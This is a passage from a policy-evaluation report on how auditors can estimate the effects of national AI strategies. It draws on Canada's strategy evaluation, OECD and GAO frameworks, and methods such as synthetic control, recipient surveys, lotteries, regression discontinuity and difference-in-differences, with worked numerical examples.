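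Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) covers the phase that began in 2021, with a budget of C$443.8 million over ten years. One of its questions is whether Canada has maintained its international profile and its competitiveness in AI research. The strategy had targets on two international rankings. Canada met its target on the Global AI Index by coming third in the G7 but missed its target on Stanford's ranking, so the result for the same country and policies depended on the ranking used.

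The first result has not lasted either. In the 2025 edition of the Global AI Index, Canada was eighth, behind the United States, the UK and France, which makes it fourth in the G7. France's rise is enough to account for the lost place. The French auditors count that rise as a success, but it would count against the Canadian strategy even if Canada had done everything it promised. The evaluators also report a third, much worse ranking, in which Canada was 28th among OECD countries in the share of firms using AI. This ranking is probably the most relevant to Canada's 60% adoption target.

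Rankings can still help an auditor decide where to look. It is usually better to compare growth in the underlying figures, such as the number of AI researchers, in several countries over several years under one definition. France has more than 4,000 such researchers, the third-highest number in the world. This ranking does not show how many there were before 2018 or how fast the number grew in similar countries, which an auditor needs to know to judge whether the strategy contributed.

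### Reviews by the OECD

The OECD examines national AI policies in far more detail than any ranking does. It reviewed Germany in 2024, and then all the EU's member states together. The first volume of the joint review, *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, came out in November 2025. For that review, the OECD surveyed governments and interviewed policymakers during 2024. It then mapped what each country was doing about data, computing infrastructure, research, skills and support for firms, and in five sectors including health and agriculture.

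The OECD says the main aim of that volume is to take stock of implementation, so it is an international version of the delivery audit and has the same limit. It also depends heavily on what officials tell the reviewers. In its note on France, the OECD reports that the government uses performance indicators and that external evaluations of the strategy have taken place. In the same month, the Cour des comptes criticised the government for starting two new phases without a thorough evaluation of the earlier ones. Both can be right, because evaluators may have examined parts of the strategy but not the whole. But someone who read only the OECD's note would probably think that France knew more about its results than it did.

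The OECD's second volume (2026) turns from policies to outcomes, examining how far farms, hospitals, manufacturers and transport companies have adopted AI. It draws on existing literature, interviews and workshops. This evidence can show why hospitals in one country use more AI than those in another, for example because they share patient data more easily, and an auditor could use it to judge whether a programme tackled the right obstacle. It does not show how much AI the hospitals would have used without the programme, which neither volume is intended to estimate.

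In 2025 the Cour des comptes remarked that there was no recent OECD benchmark of national AI policies. Three months later the OECD (2026) published one, the OECD.AI Index. Its five components follow the recommendations to governments in the OECD's AI Principles, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change. An expert group met eight times over two years to help design it. Its 28 indicators are all specific to AI, so it avoids the postal service problem.

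The index covers only OECD members for now, and its compilers fill some gaps in the data with estimates. The OECD says that it is "not intended as a country ranking" and warns readers to be careful with year-to-year changes, since the indicators may change. The more serious limit for an audit is that the index tracks how far countries have put the recommendations into practice, so a high score is mainly evidence of policy rather than of whether the policy worked. The index is still a good source on what other governments have done, which the French auditors lacked.

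### The GAO framework

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, sets out its own framework for assessing how competitive the United States is in AI. A bipartisan group of senators asked for it, and the work took more than two years, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The framework groups the relevant factors under science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. Analysts using it are also asked to consider the risks of using AI, including lost jobs and higher energy consumption.

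GAO says analysts can use the framework to compare the United States with other nations or to follow its progress over time, and then to identify policy options. Comparing over time means taking the simple before-and-after difference, which in Canada's case would count all 48 points of a rise in adoption as the strategy's effect. A comparison with other nations at one moment shows who is ahead, but the United States was ahead in AI before any federal strategy existed. Analysts would come closer to a counterfactual by combining the two and asking whether the American lead had grown faster or slower than it did before the strategy.

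The framework is meant for choosing future policy, which may be why it doesn't cover the effects of past policy. An ex post auditor can still use it as a checklist. An auditor who finds that American AI research grew after a federal programme would have to consider changes in the framework's other areas, such as immigration rules or private investment, before crediting the programme.

### Synthetic control

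No single country is a good stand-in for France. Germany has a similar economy but a different university system, and the UK has strong AI research but left the EU during the first phase of the French strategy. Synthetic control combines several countries, weighted to match the audited country's record before its strategy began, and uses their combined later record as the counterfactual. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, using a combination of other Spanish regions for comparison.

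Write Y(t) for the outcome in the audited country in year t, and Y₁(t), Y₂(t) and so on for the outcome in the other countries. The estimate is:

effect in year t = Y(t) − [w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + … + wₙYₙ(t)]

The weights w₁ to wₙ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The analyst chooses them so that the expression in brackets is as close as possible to Y(t) in the years before the strategy. Analysts usually match other characteristics too, such as income per head.

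Suppose a country starts an AI strategy in 2018, and the outcome is the number of AI papers its researchers publish per million inhabitants. Countries A, B and C have no strategy. A mixture of 60% A and 40% B matches the audited country's outcome exactly from 2015 to 2017, so C gets a weight of zero.

| Year | Audited country | A | B | C | 0.6 × A + 0.4 × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 14 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 14 |
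| 2016 | 17 | 15 | 20 | 45 | 17 |
| 2017 | 24 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 24 |
| 2022 | 45 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 38 |

The audited country publishes 21 more papers per million in 2022 than in 2017. The mixture rises by 14 over the same period, so the estimated effect of the strategy is 45 − 38 = 7 papers per million. An auditor who compared the country only with A would have seen the gap grow from 4 papers per million in 2017 to 15 in 2022, and would have estimated the effect at 11.

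To find out whether a gap of 7 is large, the analyst repeats the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had started a strategy in 2018. None of them did, so any gap is noise. If gaps of 7 or more are common, the audited country's result is weak evidence that its strategy had an effect.

Synthetic control has two advantages for an audit. The weights are public, so a ministry that objects to the result can see which countries make up the comparison and say what is wrong with the choice. The analyst can also settle the weights before looking at any data from after 2018, which leaves less room to pick a flattering comparison than choosing among rankings does.

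No published study seems to have applied the method to a national AI strategy. One reason is that the method needs many comparison countries. With only three, even the best possible result, in which the audited country has the largest gap of all four, would happen by chance one time in four. To get this down to one in twenty, the usual standard in statistics, an analyst needs at least 19 comparison countries. The best-known application of the method, to California's 1988 tobacco control programme, used 38 other American states and almost two decades of earlier data. In most countries, figures on AI adoption by firms do not go back nearly that far.

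The comparison countries should also have no AI strategy, but few rich countries lack one. Canada launched its strategy in 2017 and France followed in 2018, when the EU encouraged all its members to adopt one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, and that others are in preparation in sub-Saharan Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East. The countries that still have none are therefore mostly poor, and no mixture of them resembles France. Ending the comparison when the other countries adopt their strategies leaves only a year or two, which is barely enough time for early steps such as appointing professors.

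Suppose that B in the example had also adopted a strategy in 2019, and that this added 5 papers per million by 2022. Without the strategy, B would have had 45 papers per million instead of 50, the mixture would have had 36, and the true effect in the audited country would be 9. The estimate of 7 is too low because part of the comparison group also had a strategy.

Researchers moving between countries can push the error the other way. If the audited country's new research chairs attracted scientists from B, and B would otherwise have published 55 papers per million, the mixture should have been 40 and the true effect is only 5. This is likely to happen because national strategies compete for the same few thousand people, and the countries most similar to France are also the most likely to lose researchers to it. Distant countries would be less affected, but they make worse matches.

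Generative AI causes a different problem, because it may have helped some countries more than others. A shock that affects every country equally cancels out, since it raises the audited country and the mixture by the same amount. But if generative AI added 10 papers per million in the audited country, because it already had many good mathematicians, and only 4 in A and B, then 6 of the 7 papers credited to the strategy would come from this difference. Data from before 2018 could not have revealed the problem, because they show how countries developed before the shock, not how each would respond to it. French auditors report that France had one company developing generative models at the beginning of 2023 and about ten not long afterwards. The strategy may have helped, but so may France's mathematical training, which is much older than the strategy.

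The method is more promising for estimating how much better or worse France did than it would have done with an average strategy. It would compare France with a mixture of countries that have AI strategies of their own. This estimate is arguably more useful to a parliament that will have an AI strategy anyway, but it would not justify the total amount spent, since all the strategies could be equally useless.

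Analysts could also examine one measure that few other countries have copied, such as a particular tax deduction or a type of research chair. This would leave more countries for comparison, although researchers moving between countries would still be a problem. The measure would have to be large enough to show up in national figures, which rules out a scheme like France's IA Booster.

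## Asking recipients what they would have done without the money

Evaluators often ask a firm's managers whether they would have built their AI product without a grant, and use the answer as the counterfactual. The managers may know, whereas Canada's place in an AI ranking doesn't help establish what a particular Canadian firm would have done. Lenihan, Hart and Roper (2003), in *Evaluating the Net Additionality of Industrial Development Assistance in Ireland*, used this method on firms that the Irish state had supported between 2000 and 2002. After reading many British government evaluations, the economist Henry Overman (2012) wrote in *Evaluation and self-report additionality* that the method was still "remarkably popular" with policymakers, which he found a little depressing.

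### From answers to a rate

A typical questionnaire asks the manager of a funded project whether, without the grant, the project would have gone ahead unchanged, on a smaller scale, later, or not at all. The evaluator gives each answer a weight, which is the share of the project that the grant caused. "Unchanged" gets 0, "not at all" gets 1, and the other answers get values in between.

additionality rate = sum of (share of recipients giving each answer × weight of that answer)

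Suppose 20% of recipients would have gone ahead unchanged, 50% would have gone ahead at half size, and 30% would have dropped the project. The additionality rate is 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.55, so deadweight is 45%. The 0.5 weight is only as reliable as recipients' answers to a follow-up question about how much smaller the project would have been, and without that question the evaluator has to guess the weight.

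A recipient who would have gone ahead later without the money is harder to assess. If a grant brings ten jobs forward by two years, it adds twenty job-years of work and nothing after that, because the jobs would have existed by then anyway. An auditor would find ten additional jobs in the first year but none in the third.

Some surveys use ratings instead. In *Survey Questions for Impact Evaluations which rely on beneficiaries self-assessment*, Collins, Balarajan and Bryson (2011) tested a pair of questions for the British business ministry. Managers scored their firm's current performance from 1 to 10 against similar firms, then gave the score they thought it would have had without the support. The estimated effect is the first score minus the second.

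### How the Canadian evaluators gathered their evidence

The evaluation of the second phase of Canada's AI strategy, by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, includes questions of the first kind. Its cover is dated January 2025, but it covers events up to 31 March 2025 and contains full-year figures for 2024–25, so the department must have finished it later. The department is in charge of the strategy, and its own audit and evaluation branch carried out the evaluation.

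The evaluation drew on five kinds of evidence: documents and literature, the performance and financial data of the funded organisations, four case studies, 38 interviews and online surveys. The interviewees were six department managers, 14 executives or board members of the organisations that deliver the strategy, 15 research chairs and scientific advisers, and three members of a programme committee. All of them helped run the strategy, advised on it or received its money, so their near-unanimous view that public funding was important is weak evidence. People involved in the strategy also helped choose the case studies.

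The evaluators acknowledged that Canada's many other federal AI schemes made it difficult to attribute results to this one. Their remedy was to explore the question with people in the field, which left the counterfactual largely to the interviews and surveys. Five groups received a survey:

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and others leading cluster projects | 61 | 34 | 56% |
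| Research chairs | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| Industry partners of Mila | 228 | 68 | 30% |
| Industry partners of the Vector Institute | 112 | 34 | 30% |
| Industry partners of Amii | 334 | 67 | 20% |

The clusters are five organisations, each built around an industry or technology, that use federal money to support joint AI projects between companies. For the cluster projects and the chairs, the evaluators report what would have happened without the money, but they do not report this for the partners of the three research institutes.

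### What firms and researchers answered

The cluster firms could choose more than one answer:

| Without the cluster's money, the firm would have | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| reduced the scope of the project | 63% |
| delayed the project (by 1.7 years on average) | 59% |
| put fewer staff on it | 53% |
| not gone ahead | 38% |
| looked for other federal money | 34% |
| used its own money | 22% |
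| looked for provincial or territorial money | 22% |
| looked for private money | 22% |
| moved a facility to another country | 6% |

These percentages all match whole numbers of firms out of 32, which suggests that two of the 34 skipped the question. In that case, 12 firms said they would have dropped their projects. The evaluators report that the rest would have gone ahead with a smaller scope, a delay or fewer staff. So it seems no firm said it would have done the same project at the same time and size, which would be remarkable for any subsidy.

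If all 29 project leaders who did not answer would have gone ahead without the money, the share of projects that would have been dropped falls to 12 out of 61, or 20%. If none of them would have, it rises to 41 out of 61, or 67%.

A third of the firms said they would have looked for federal money elsewhere. Some would presumably have found it, and Ottawa would have paid for those projects anyway, from a different budget. Yet 88% said that the clusters provided funding they could not get from other sources. The two answers are compatible if the firms expected to look and fail, but the survey cannot confirm that they would have failed.

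Among the chairs, 42% said their research would not have occurred without the programme's funding, and about half said its scope, quality or timing would have suffered. Most of the 42% would probably still have been professors somewhere, doing whatever research their other grants allowed. The loss to Canada would have been the difference between the research they did and the research they would have done instead, which the survey did not measure.

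The evaluators also report that 61% of the chairs had considered a post abroad, with 40% looking only abroad and 21% looking both abroad and in Canada. They take this as evidence that the programme helped attract and keep researchers. But many people who consider a job abroad never get an offer, or turn it down for family reasons, so the 61% is closer to an upper limit on the share of chairs the programme kept in Canada than to an estimate of that share.

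### From 162 jobs to 62

The cluster survey also shows how much the choice of weights matters. Firms reported an average of 3.6 additional full-time jobs per project, and the evaluators multiplied this by 45 projects to get 162 jobs. This is a gross figure. To turn it into a net one, an analyst has to decide what the other 62% of projects would have looked like without the money:

| Size at which the other 62% would have gone ahead | Additionality rate | Additional jobs |
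|---|---|---|
| Full size | 38% | 62 |
| Three-quarters | 53.5% | 87 |
| Half | 69% | 112 |
| A quarter | 84.5% | 137 |

The firms' answers are the same in every row. The top row is too strict, since 53% of them said they would have put fewer staff on the project, though they did not say how many fewer. Applying the half-size assumption only to those firms gives about 104 jobs.

All these figures assume that the dropped projects would have created as many jobs as the others. They might well have created fewer, because firms that cannot go ahead without a grant are often small. If the other projects would have gone ahead at full size but 1.7 years late, the grants added about 170 job-years through those projects' 100 jobs, but no lasting increase in employment.

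The forecast in the projects' own activity reports was much higher, at 562 new jobs by 2025–26. The evaluators think delays explain the slow progress, so some of the missing 400 jobs may have appeared since. Even if all 562 did, the rates in the table's first and third rows would reduce the total to 214 or 388. The reports also forecast 1,006 "maintained" jobs, which is itself a counterfactual claim, because a maintained job is a result of the programme only if it would otherwise have disappeared.

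None of these calculations accounts for displacement. Highly qualified staff (graduates, typically with at least five years' experience) filled 89% of the new jobs. More than a third of the cluster firms named difficulty attracting or keeping AI experts as a major barrier, so many of their hires had probably left another Canadian employer. Under the British Treasury's default assumption of full displacement, every row would show zero net jobs.

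### Why recipients may be wrong

Collins and colleagues warn that firms may overstate a scheme's benefits because they want it to continue. The Canadian clusters had AI money only until 2025–26, so a firm hoping for another round had little to gain by reporting that it would have managed without the first. Researchers have the same incentive to exaggerate, and 84% of the chairs called the strategy extremely important.

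The answers also depend on who asks. The Vector Institute surveyed its own industry partners, while the department surveyed those of Mila and Amii. In the institutes' performance data for 2024–25, between 67% and 100% of partners reported new or improved products, services or processes. In the surveys, 53% had developed a new AI solution and 28% had improved one. The definitions differ a little, and some partners may have done both, but the department describes the survey results as more moderate.

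Even an honest manager may not know the answer. When the British researchers tested their rating questions in 16 interviews, mostly with small firms, some managers could not remember which scheme they had been on. Others compared their firm with where they wanted it to be, or with a successful local business in a different trade. A score of 5 could mean that the scheme had made no difference, that the manager had no idea how other firms were doing, or that the firm had not yet acted on the advice. Asked a related question, one manager credited the scheme with significant benefits, but further questioning revealed that they had nothing to do with it.

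A manager who has received a grant has little reason to find out whether a bank or an investor would have funded the project. If the manager later tells an evaluator that no other money was available, the answer may be sincere but wrong.

Managers know even less about their rivals. They may be able to say how many engineers they hired, but not how many a competitor would have hired if the engineers had still been looking for work. A survey of recipients will therefore tend to miss displacement.

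Non-response can distort the result in either direction, because firms that gained nothing may not reply while firms with a grievance may be keen to. A response rate of 56% does not show which group is missing.

### Checking the answers against experiments

If the state allocates support by lottery, researchers can measure its effect by comparing winners with losers, then check whether the winners' own estimates agree. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, did this for three American employment programmes. They estimated the effect for different groups of participants and checked whether those who gained most were also the most likely to say the programme had helped them. They found essentially no relationship in two of the programmes. In the third, Connecticut's Jobs First, they found a modest one, mainly among older participants, and suspect that better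 wording of the question explains it.

Participants seemed to rely on shortcuts, such as how much help they had received or whether their situation had improved since they joined. The second shortcut is a before-and-after comparison. A software firm that took a grant in 2022 and doubled its staff by 2025 would be wrong to attribute all of that growth to the grant, since AI firms did well in those years with or without subsidies.

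The evidence on business owners is closer to the Canadian case. In *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, McKenzie surveyed participants in a large business plan competition whose winners were chosen partly by chance and received US$50,000 each on average. Winners and losers estimated how likely they would have been to run a firm, and what its staff and monthly sales would have been, if the result had gone the other way. The losers estimated reasonably accurately how much winning would have raised their chance of running a firm, but the winners, the only group questioned in surveys like the Canadian one, overestimated what the grant had done for them.

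Other results are more encouraging. Pamela Jakiela and co-authors studied cash grants and business training for young people in Africa, and found that participants held "remarkably accurate beliefs" about how the programmes affected the kind of work they went on to do. Mueller and Gaus (2018), in *Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions*, ran 40 small online trials with a seven-minute video about organ donation. Viewers rated their attitudes or knowledge after watching it, then estimated what their rating would have been without it. These estimates matched the experimental results regardless of the viewers' education, the outcome measured or the order of the questions.

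But remembering what one thought before a short video is much easier than estimating how many people a firm would have hired over three years. Mueller and Gaus had found in earlier work that self-estimates were less accurate for behaviour than for attitudes. They attributed this to the many other influences on behaviour, and hiring, too, depends on many things besides the money.

On this evidence, the most credible Canadian answer is probably whether the project would have gone ahead at all, because the question asks for a yes or no about a decision the manager actually made. The job numbers are harder to answer because the manager has to estimate quantities. McKenzie's winners suggest that even the 38% for whether the project would have gone ahead is too high.

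Studies of local business incentives in the United States, such as tax breaks for a new factory, also cast doubt on high rates. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, concludes that at least 75% of subsidised firms would have made a similar decision without the incentive. The Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives* explains that this conclusion rests on 34 estimates, in which incentives changed between 2% and 25% of decisions. Bartik thinks many of the studies overestimate that share. The Canadian rate could reasonably be higher, because a firm might well drop a risky AI project for lack of money, and choosing a site for a factory is a different kind of decision. It is still hard to believe that none of the 32 firms would have done the same thing anyway.

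None of these studies tested the answers of firms with AI grants. Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues report in *Assessing an experimental approach to industrial policy evaluation* that governments have rarely used experiments in industrial policy, which leaves few opportunities for such a test.

Without one, comparing self-reported rates between schemes is risky. Overman asks why an unemployed worker's opinion of a training course should be on the same scale as a firm's opinion of a research grant, or a small firm's answer on the same scale as a large one's. The 42% for Canada's chairs and the 38% for its cluster firms therefore do not show that the chairs were the better investment. It is also risky to compare the 62% of Canadian projects that would have gone ahead in some form with the French auditors' finding that nearly half of the France 2030 projects would have done so without public money.

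### The case for asking

Despite these problems, a survey may be the only affordable option. Robert Schoeni, an economist whom Smith and colleagues quote, points to the "thousands of programs that will never be able to afford a high-quality evaluation". Many of these programmes already survey their participants, so adding a question would cost almost nothing, and one that worked would be very valuable. Smith and colleagues dismiss analyses based on the existing questions but think better questions might work, and propose some.

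The alternatives are also weaker for small schemes than they seem. Bakhshi and colleagues note that with fewer than about 300 firms, even random allocation may leave the two groups dissimilar. The Canadian survey had 61 project leaders to contact. A statistical comparison with unfunded firms would have needed to detect a modest effect among very few firms, and it could not have accounted for factors that no database records, such as the quality of a firm's directors.

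A survey can also capture changes in a project that a simple count of outcomes would miss. The Canadian firms' average delay of 1.7 years is useful to an auditor because an AI product that arrives that late may face a very different market. IWT (2012), the innovation agency of Flanders in Belgium, studied what economists call behavioural additionality, the difference a grant makes to how a firm does its research. It surveyed 382 companies, including 100 that had never been its clients, and used two control groups, which it considers essential for measuring additionality and not just effects.

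Some improvements are easy to make. Evaluators can ask how much smaller a project would have been, in bands such as "up to a quarter smaller", and include "don't know" and "too early to tell" among the answers. Government records of who received what can help managers who do not remember the scheme. Collins and colleagues also suggest making a reply to the survey a condition of the grant, which would have reduced the uncertainty about the 29 project leaders missing from the Canadian survey.

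The most valuable change is probably to ask all applicants, before the government announces its decision, what they would do without the grant. At that point no one has spent the money, so applicants cannot confuse what the grant did with what happened while they had it. They still have an incentive to say that they need the grant, so their answers should go to the evaluator rather than the officials who choose the winners. The evaluator can later check the rejected applicants' answers against what they did.

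Suppose that 100 rejected firms had answered the question, and 40 of them had said that they would drop the project if refused. A year later, 24 of these 40 have dropped it and 16 have gone ahead. Of the 60 that expected to go ahead, six have dropped it. So 60% of the firms that predicted they would drop the project did so, as did 10% of those that predicted they would not. If 38% of the winners had also expected to drop their projects, the corrected estimate would be:

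0.38 × 0.6 + 0.62 × 0.1 = 0.29

The additionality rate, counting only dropped projects, falls from 38% to 29%. This assumes winners would have behaved like rejected firms that gave the same answer. But officials usually choose stronger projects, which may find it easier to raise money elsewhere. If so, 29% is still too high.

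## Comparing funded applicants and regions with unfunded ones

Evaluators can also look at what rejected applicants went on to do, without using a questionnaire. If 42% of the firms that missed out on an AI voucher are using AI two years later, perhaps 42% of the winners would have been using it without the voucher. This comparison is open to selection bias, because officials try to pick the strongest applicants, and a region that wins a national AI programme usually had more advantages to begin with. Researchers have several ways to deal with this bias, and a few have tried them on AI programmes.

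### Drawing lots

A government can remove selection bias by choosing the winners at random. Officials check which applicants are eligible and then draw lots among them. Winners and losers are then alike on average, even in ways that no database records, such as how keen their managers are on new technology. The estimate is a subtraction:

effect = average outcome of winners − average outcome of losers

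Suppose 1,000 eligible firms apply for 400 vouchers, each worth €10,000 of AI services. Two years later, 50% of the winners use AI, against 42% of the losers. The effect is 8 percentage points, or 32 of the 400 winners. The other 168 winners that use AI would have done so anyway, so deadweight is 84% of the winners using AI, and the government has paid €125,000 for each additional user. Because of chance variation in groups of this size, the result is compatible with a true effect of about 2 to 14 points, or a cost of €70,000 to almost €600,000 per additional user.

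The design assumes that the draw affects only the winners. If winners use their new tools to take customers from losers, and the losers then cut back on technology, the gap between the two groups overstates the vouchers' effect. If losers copy the winners, the gap understates it.

Bakhshi and colleagues describe a British experiment that gave randomly chosen small firms around Manchester vouchers to buy services from creative businesses. In the six months after the projects ended, firms that received vouchers innovated more and increased their sales faster than unsuccessful applicants. After a year, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Governments could test AI vouchers, such as those South Korea has offered small firms, in the same way. The Manchester result is a good reason to follow the firms for longer than a few months, because a firm can easily let an AI subscription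 lapse once the voucher has run out.

The economist Sabrina Howell notes that public agencies resist choosing winners by lottery (*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, 2019). A minister may find it hard to explain why a weaker project got the money. One compromise is to fund the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among the rest, but the estimated effect of funding then applies only to the middle group.

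### Applicants on either side of the line

Howell looked for a case where officials had come close to drawing lots without meaning to. Many funders rank applications and pay for them in order until the money runs out. The last winner and the first loser are often almost equally good, so a difference in how they do afterwards is mostly due to the grant. Economists call this method regression discontinuity:

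effect = jump in the average outcome at the cut-off, after allowing for the score

In a hypothetical example, a panel scores AI research proposals out of 100 and funds those with 70 or more. Over the next three years, researchers who scored between 70 and 72 publish 6 papers on average, and those who scored between 67 and 69 publish 4.5. Researchers with higher scores publish more regardless of funding, at a rate of 0.1 papers per point. The two groups are three points apart, so this accounts for 0.3 of the 1.5-paper gap, and the estimated effect of the grant is 1.2 papers.

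The method assumes that nobody can precisely control which side of the cut-off an applicant falls on. If a programme officer knows the cut-off and raises a favoured applicant's score from 69 to 70, the applicants just above and just below it are no longer alike. Researchers look for signs of this by checking whether anything the grant could not have affected, such as earlier publications, also jumps at the cut-off.

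The US Department of Energy's grants to small firms under the Small Business Innovation Research programme suited the method well. Officials ranked applicants within narrow competitions, such as one on solar-powered desalination, without knowing how many a separate office would fund. Competitions averaged 11 applicants and fewer than two awards, too few to analyse one at a time, so Howell pooled 5,021 applications from 428 competitions between 1995 and 2013.

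*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an early draft of *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), reported that a first grant of $150,000 raised the share of firms that later attracted venture capital from 10% to 19%, and the share that earned revenue from 52% to 63%. On these figures, 52 of every 63 grant-holders with revenue would have had some without the grant. The published article also found that a grant roughly doubled the chance of venture capital. Howell's 2019 report adds that winners had about 19% more staff and 15% more revenue than they would have had without the grant.

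The effect on patents is harder to estimate. The 2019 report puts the increase in patents, weighted by later citations, at about 250%. Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023), in *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines*, give the 2017 article's figure as 30%. At least half of the applicants had no patents after applying, while a few had a great many citations, so the estimate probably depends a lot on the statistical model. An auditor would do better to rely on the results for staff and finance.

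Howell also found that the rankings by the department's experts, who were supposed to pick the best firms, had no relation to how well the firms later did. This makes the study more useful, because if rank does not matter, the results probably also hold for firms ranked well above or below the funding cutoff.

Too few firms competed for the programme's second grants, worth up to $1 million, for Howell to use the same method. She compared winners with losers directly, which probably overstates the grants' effect because the winners may have been stronger firms to begin with. Even so, she found no significant effect on staff or revenue, though citation-weighted patents doubled. In 2014 she suggested moving money from the large, late grants to a larger number of small, early ones.

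European evidence shows the opposite pattern. Santoleri and co-authors compared applicants on either side of the cut-offs for the SME Instrument, a grant scheme for small firms within Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. According to Adda and colleagues, they found that early grants had no effect, while later ones raised citation-weighted patents by 15 to 31%. The type of work funded may explain the difference. The early European grants paid for working out a business concept, whereas the American ones paid for proof-of-concept work such as testing a prototype, and Howell thinks the prototypes persuaded investors. *The causal effects of R&D grants*, a presentation on the same question, also cites an Italian study that used a cut-off and found no effect, and warns that studies of one region or industry may not apply elsewhere.

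It is uncertain how far this applies to AI start-ups. Howell found that the grants had a larger effect when venture capital was scarce, and that energy start-ups need more capital and more time than the technology firms investors usually back. AI start-ups had much less trouble finding investors in the early 2020s, so grants probably added less. But the American grants had a larger effect on venture capital in cities that already had a lot of it, which would favour AI firms in places like Paris.

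### When rejected researchers find other money

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) used the same approach on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. A good enough score raised the chance of an NIH grant without guaranteeing it. In such cases, which economists call "fuzzy", the jump at the cut-off reflects only the applicants whose funding depended on crossing it, so researchers scale it up:

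effect of a grant = jump in the outcome ÷ jump in the share of applicants funded

Adda and colleagues report that Jacob and Lefgren found that funding led to only about one additional publication over five years. Jacob and Lefgren thought this estimate was too low, largely because rejected researchers may have found money elsewhere, such as from the National Science Foundation.

If some rejected applicants get funded elsewhere, whether comparing them with funded applicants gives the right estimate depends on what parliament wants to know. Suppose a grant leads to five more papers than no money at all, and 60% of rejected researchers get a similar grant from someone else. The rejected researchers then publish three extra papers on average, and the comparison gives an effect of two. Two is the right estimate of what this funder added, because the rejected researchers did get the other money,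 but it understates the effect of research funding itself, which is five.

Norway has one main funder for all scientific disciplines, the Research Council of Norway, so researchers it rejects have fewer other places to apply. Adda and colleagues matched 13,474 applications to the council with the applicants' later publications. They were not certain which panel had judged each application, so they estimated the funding cut-offs. Reaching the cut-off raised the chance of funding by about 23 percentage points. In their preferred analysis, a grant led to 5.14 more articles over three years, compared with an average of 9.07 articles for unfunded applications.

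An estimated effect of 5.14 articles and a jump of 0.226 in the share funded imply that applicants just above the funding line published about 1.2 more articles than those just below it. Dividing that difference by 0.226 multiplies it, and any error in it, by more than four. When Adda and colleagues also controlled for the year of application, the estimated effect of a grant fell to 1.23 articles, which is too small to distinguish from chance. They still prefer the larger estimate, but an auditor would be safer with the smaller one, because funding rates and publication counts can both change from year to year for reasons unrelated to the grant.

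The smaller figure is so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from a loss of two or three articles to a gain of five. But the study also compares funded and unfunded applications that panels had given the same final grade. Allowing for the year, this comparison shows a gain of 1.2 articles, so roughly one additional article in three years is a reasonable estimate.

Other studies suggest that grants have the most effect where researchers have few alternatives. Ina Ganguli, whom Adda and colleagues cite, found that emergency grants to Soviet scientists after the collapse of the USSR more than doubled their publications. The pattern is not firm, since *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, a 2014 study of Russian medical researchers, found no difference in later output between winners and rejected applicants. If the pattern holds, public grants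 probably have a modest effect on AI researchers, because many of them can get money and computing power from companies.

The Norwegian results also apply only to applicants near the cut-off. Researchers with better grades published more above the line but not below it, so the top applicants differ from those who barely qualified and may gain more or less from a grant. National AI strategies spend a lot on people at the top, such as the holders of Canada's research chairs, and results for borderline applicants are a poor guide to what that spending achieves. The results are much more useful to a finance ministry deciding whether to make a grant budget slightly bigger or smaller, because borderline applicants would gain or lose grants as a result.

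### Comparing changes instead of levels

When a government picks cities for a programme, there may be no ranked list with a line through it. Evaluators can then compare how much the chosen cities and the others changed:

effect = (after − before in the chosen cities) − (after − before in the other cities)

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the programme, the funded and unfunded groups would have changed by the same amount, which economists call parallel trends. The groups do not have to start at the same level. Synthetic control weights the comparison group so that its past outcomes match those of the funded group, whereas difference-in-differences usually leaves the comparison cities unweighted.

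Here is an example with AI patents per million inhabitants, where the government makes one city an AI zone in 2019:

| | 2018 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone city | 40 | 100 | +60 |
| Other city | 20 | 50 | +30 |

The estimated effect is 60 − 30 = 30 patents per million. But patents per million grew by 150% in both cities, so an evaluator who assumes that they would have grown by the same percentage without the funding finds no effect. Analysts often take logarithms of such figures, which amounts to comparing percentages. The choice between absolute and percentage growth matters most when the funded cities started well ahead, as they usually do in AI.

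With many cities and years, researchers put the same idea into a regression. *The Impact of Industrial Zone* (2023), a study of China's older high-tech zones, uses a typical one:

Y(i,t) = α(i) + λ(t) + δD(i,t) + βX(i,t) + ε(i,t)

Y is the outcome in city i and year t. α accounts for a city's permanent characteristics, and λ for everything that affected all cities in a given year. D is 1 when the city has a zone and 0 otherwise, so δ is the effect of the zone. X covers other measured characteristics that change over time, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

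The study calls the zones a good natural experiment because they opened in different years. This helps to separate the effect of a zone from that of a national event in a single year, but it doesn't make the choice of cities random. The government may well have started with the most promising ones.

The method has a similar weakness with firms. Levratto and Quignon (2021), in *Innovation Performance and the Signal Effect*, compared small European firms that received innovation grants with similar firms that did not, between 2008 and 2017. They found that proof-of-concept grants led to more patent applications, while Santoleri and co-authors found no effect of early grants near the SME Instrument's cut-offs. A firm tends to apply for a grant when it has a new idea, which it might have patented anyway. Comparing applicants with other applicants removes this problem, but matching on size and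 past patents does not.

### China's AI pilot zones

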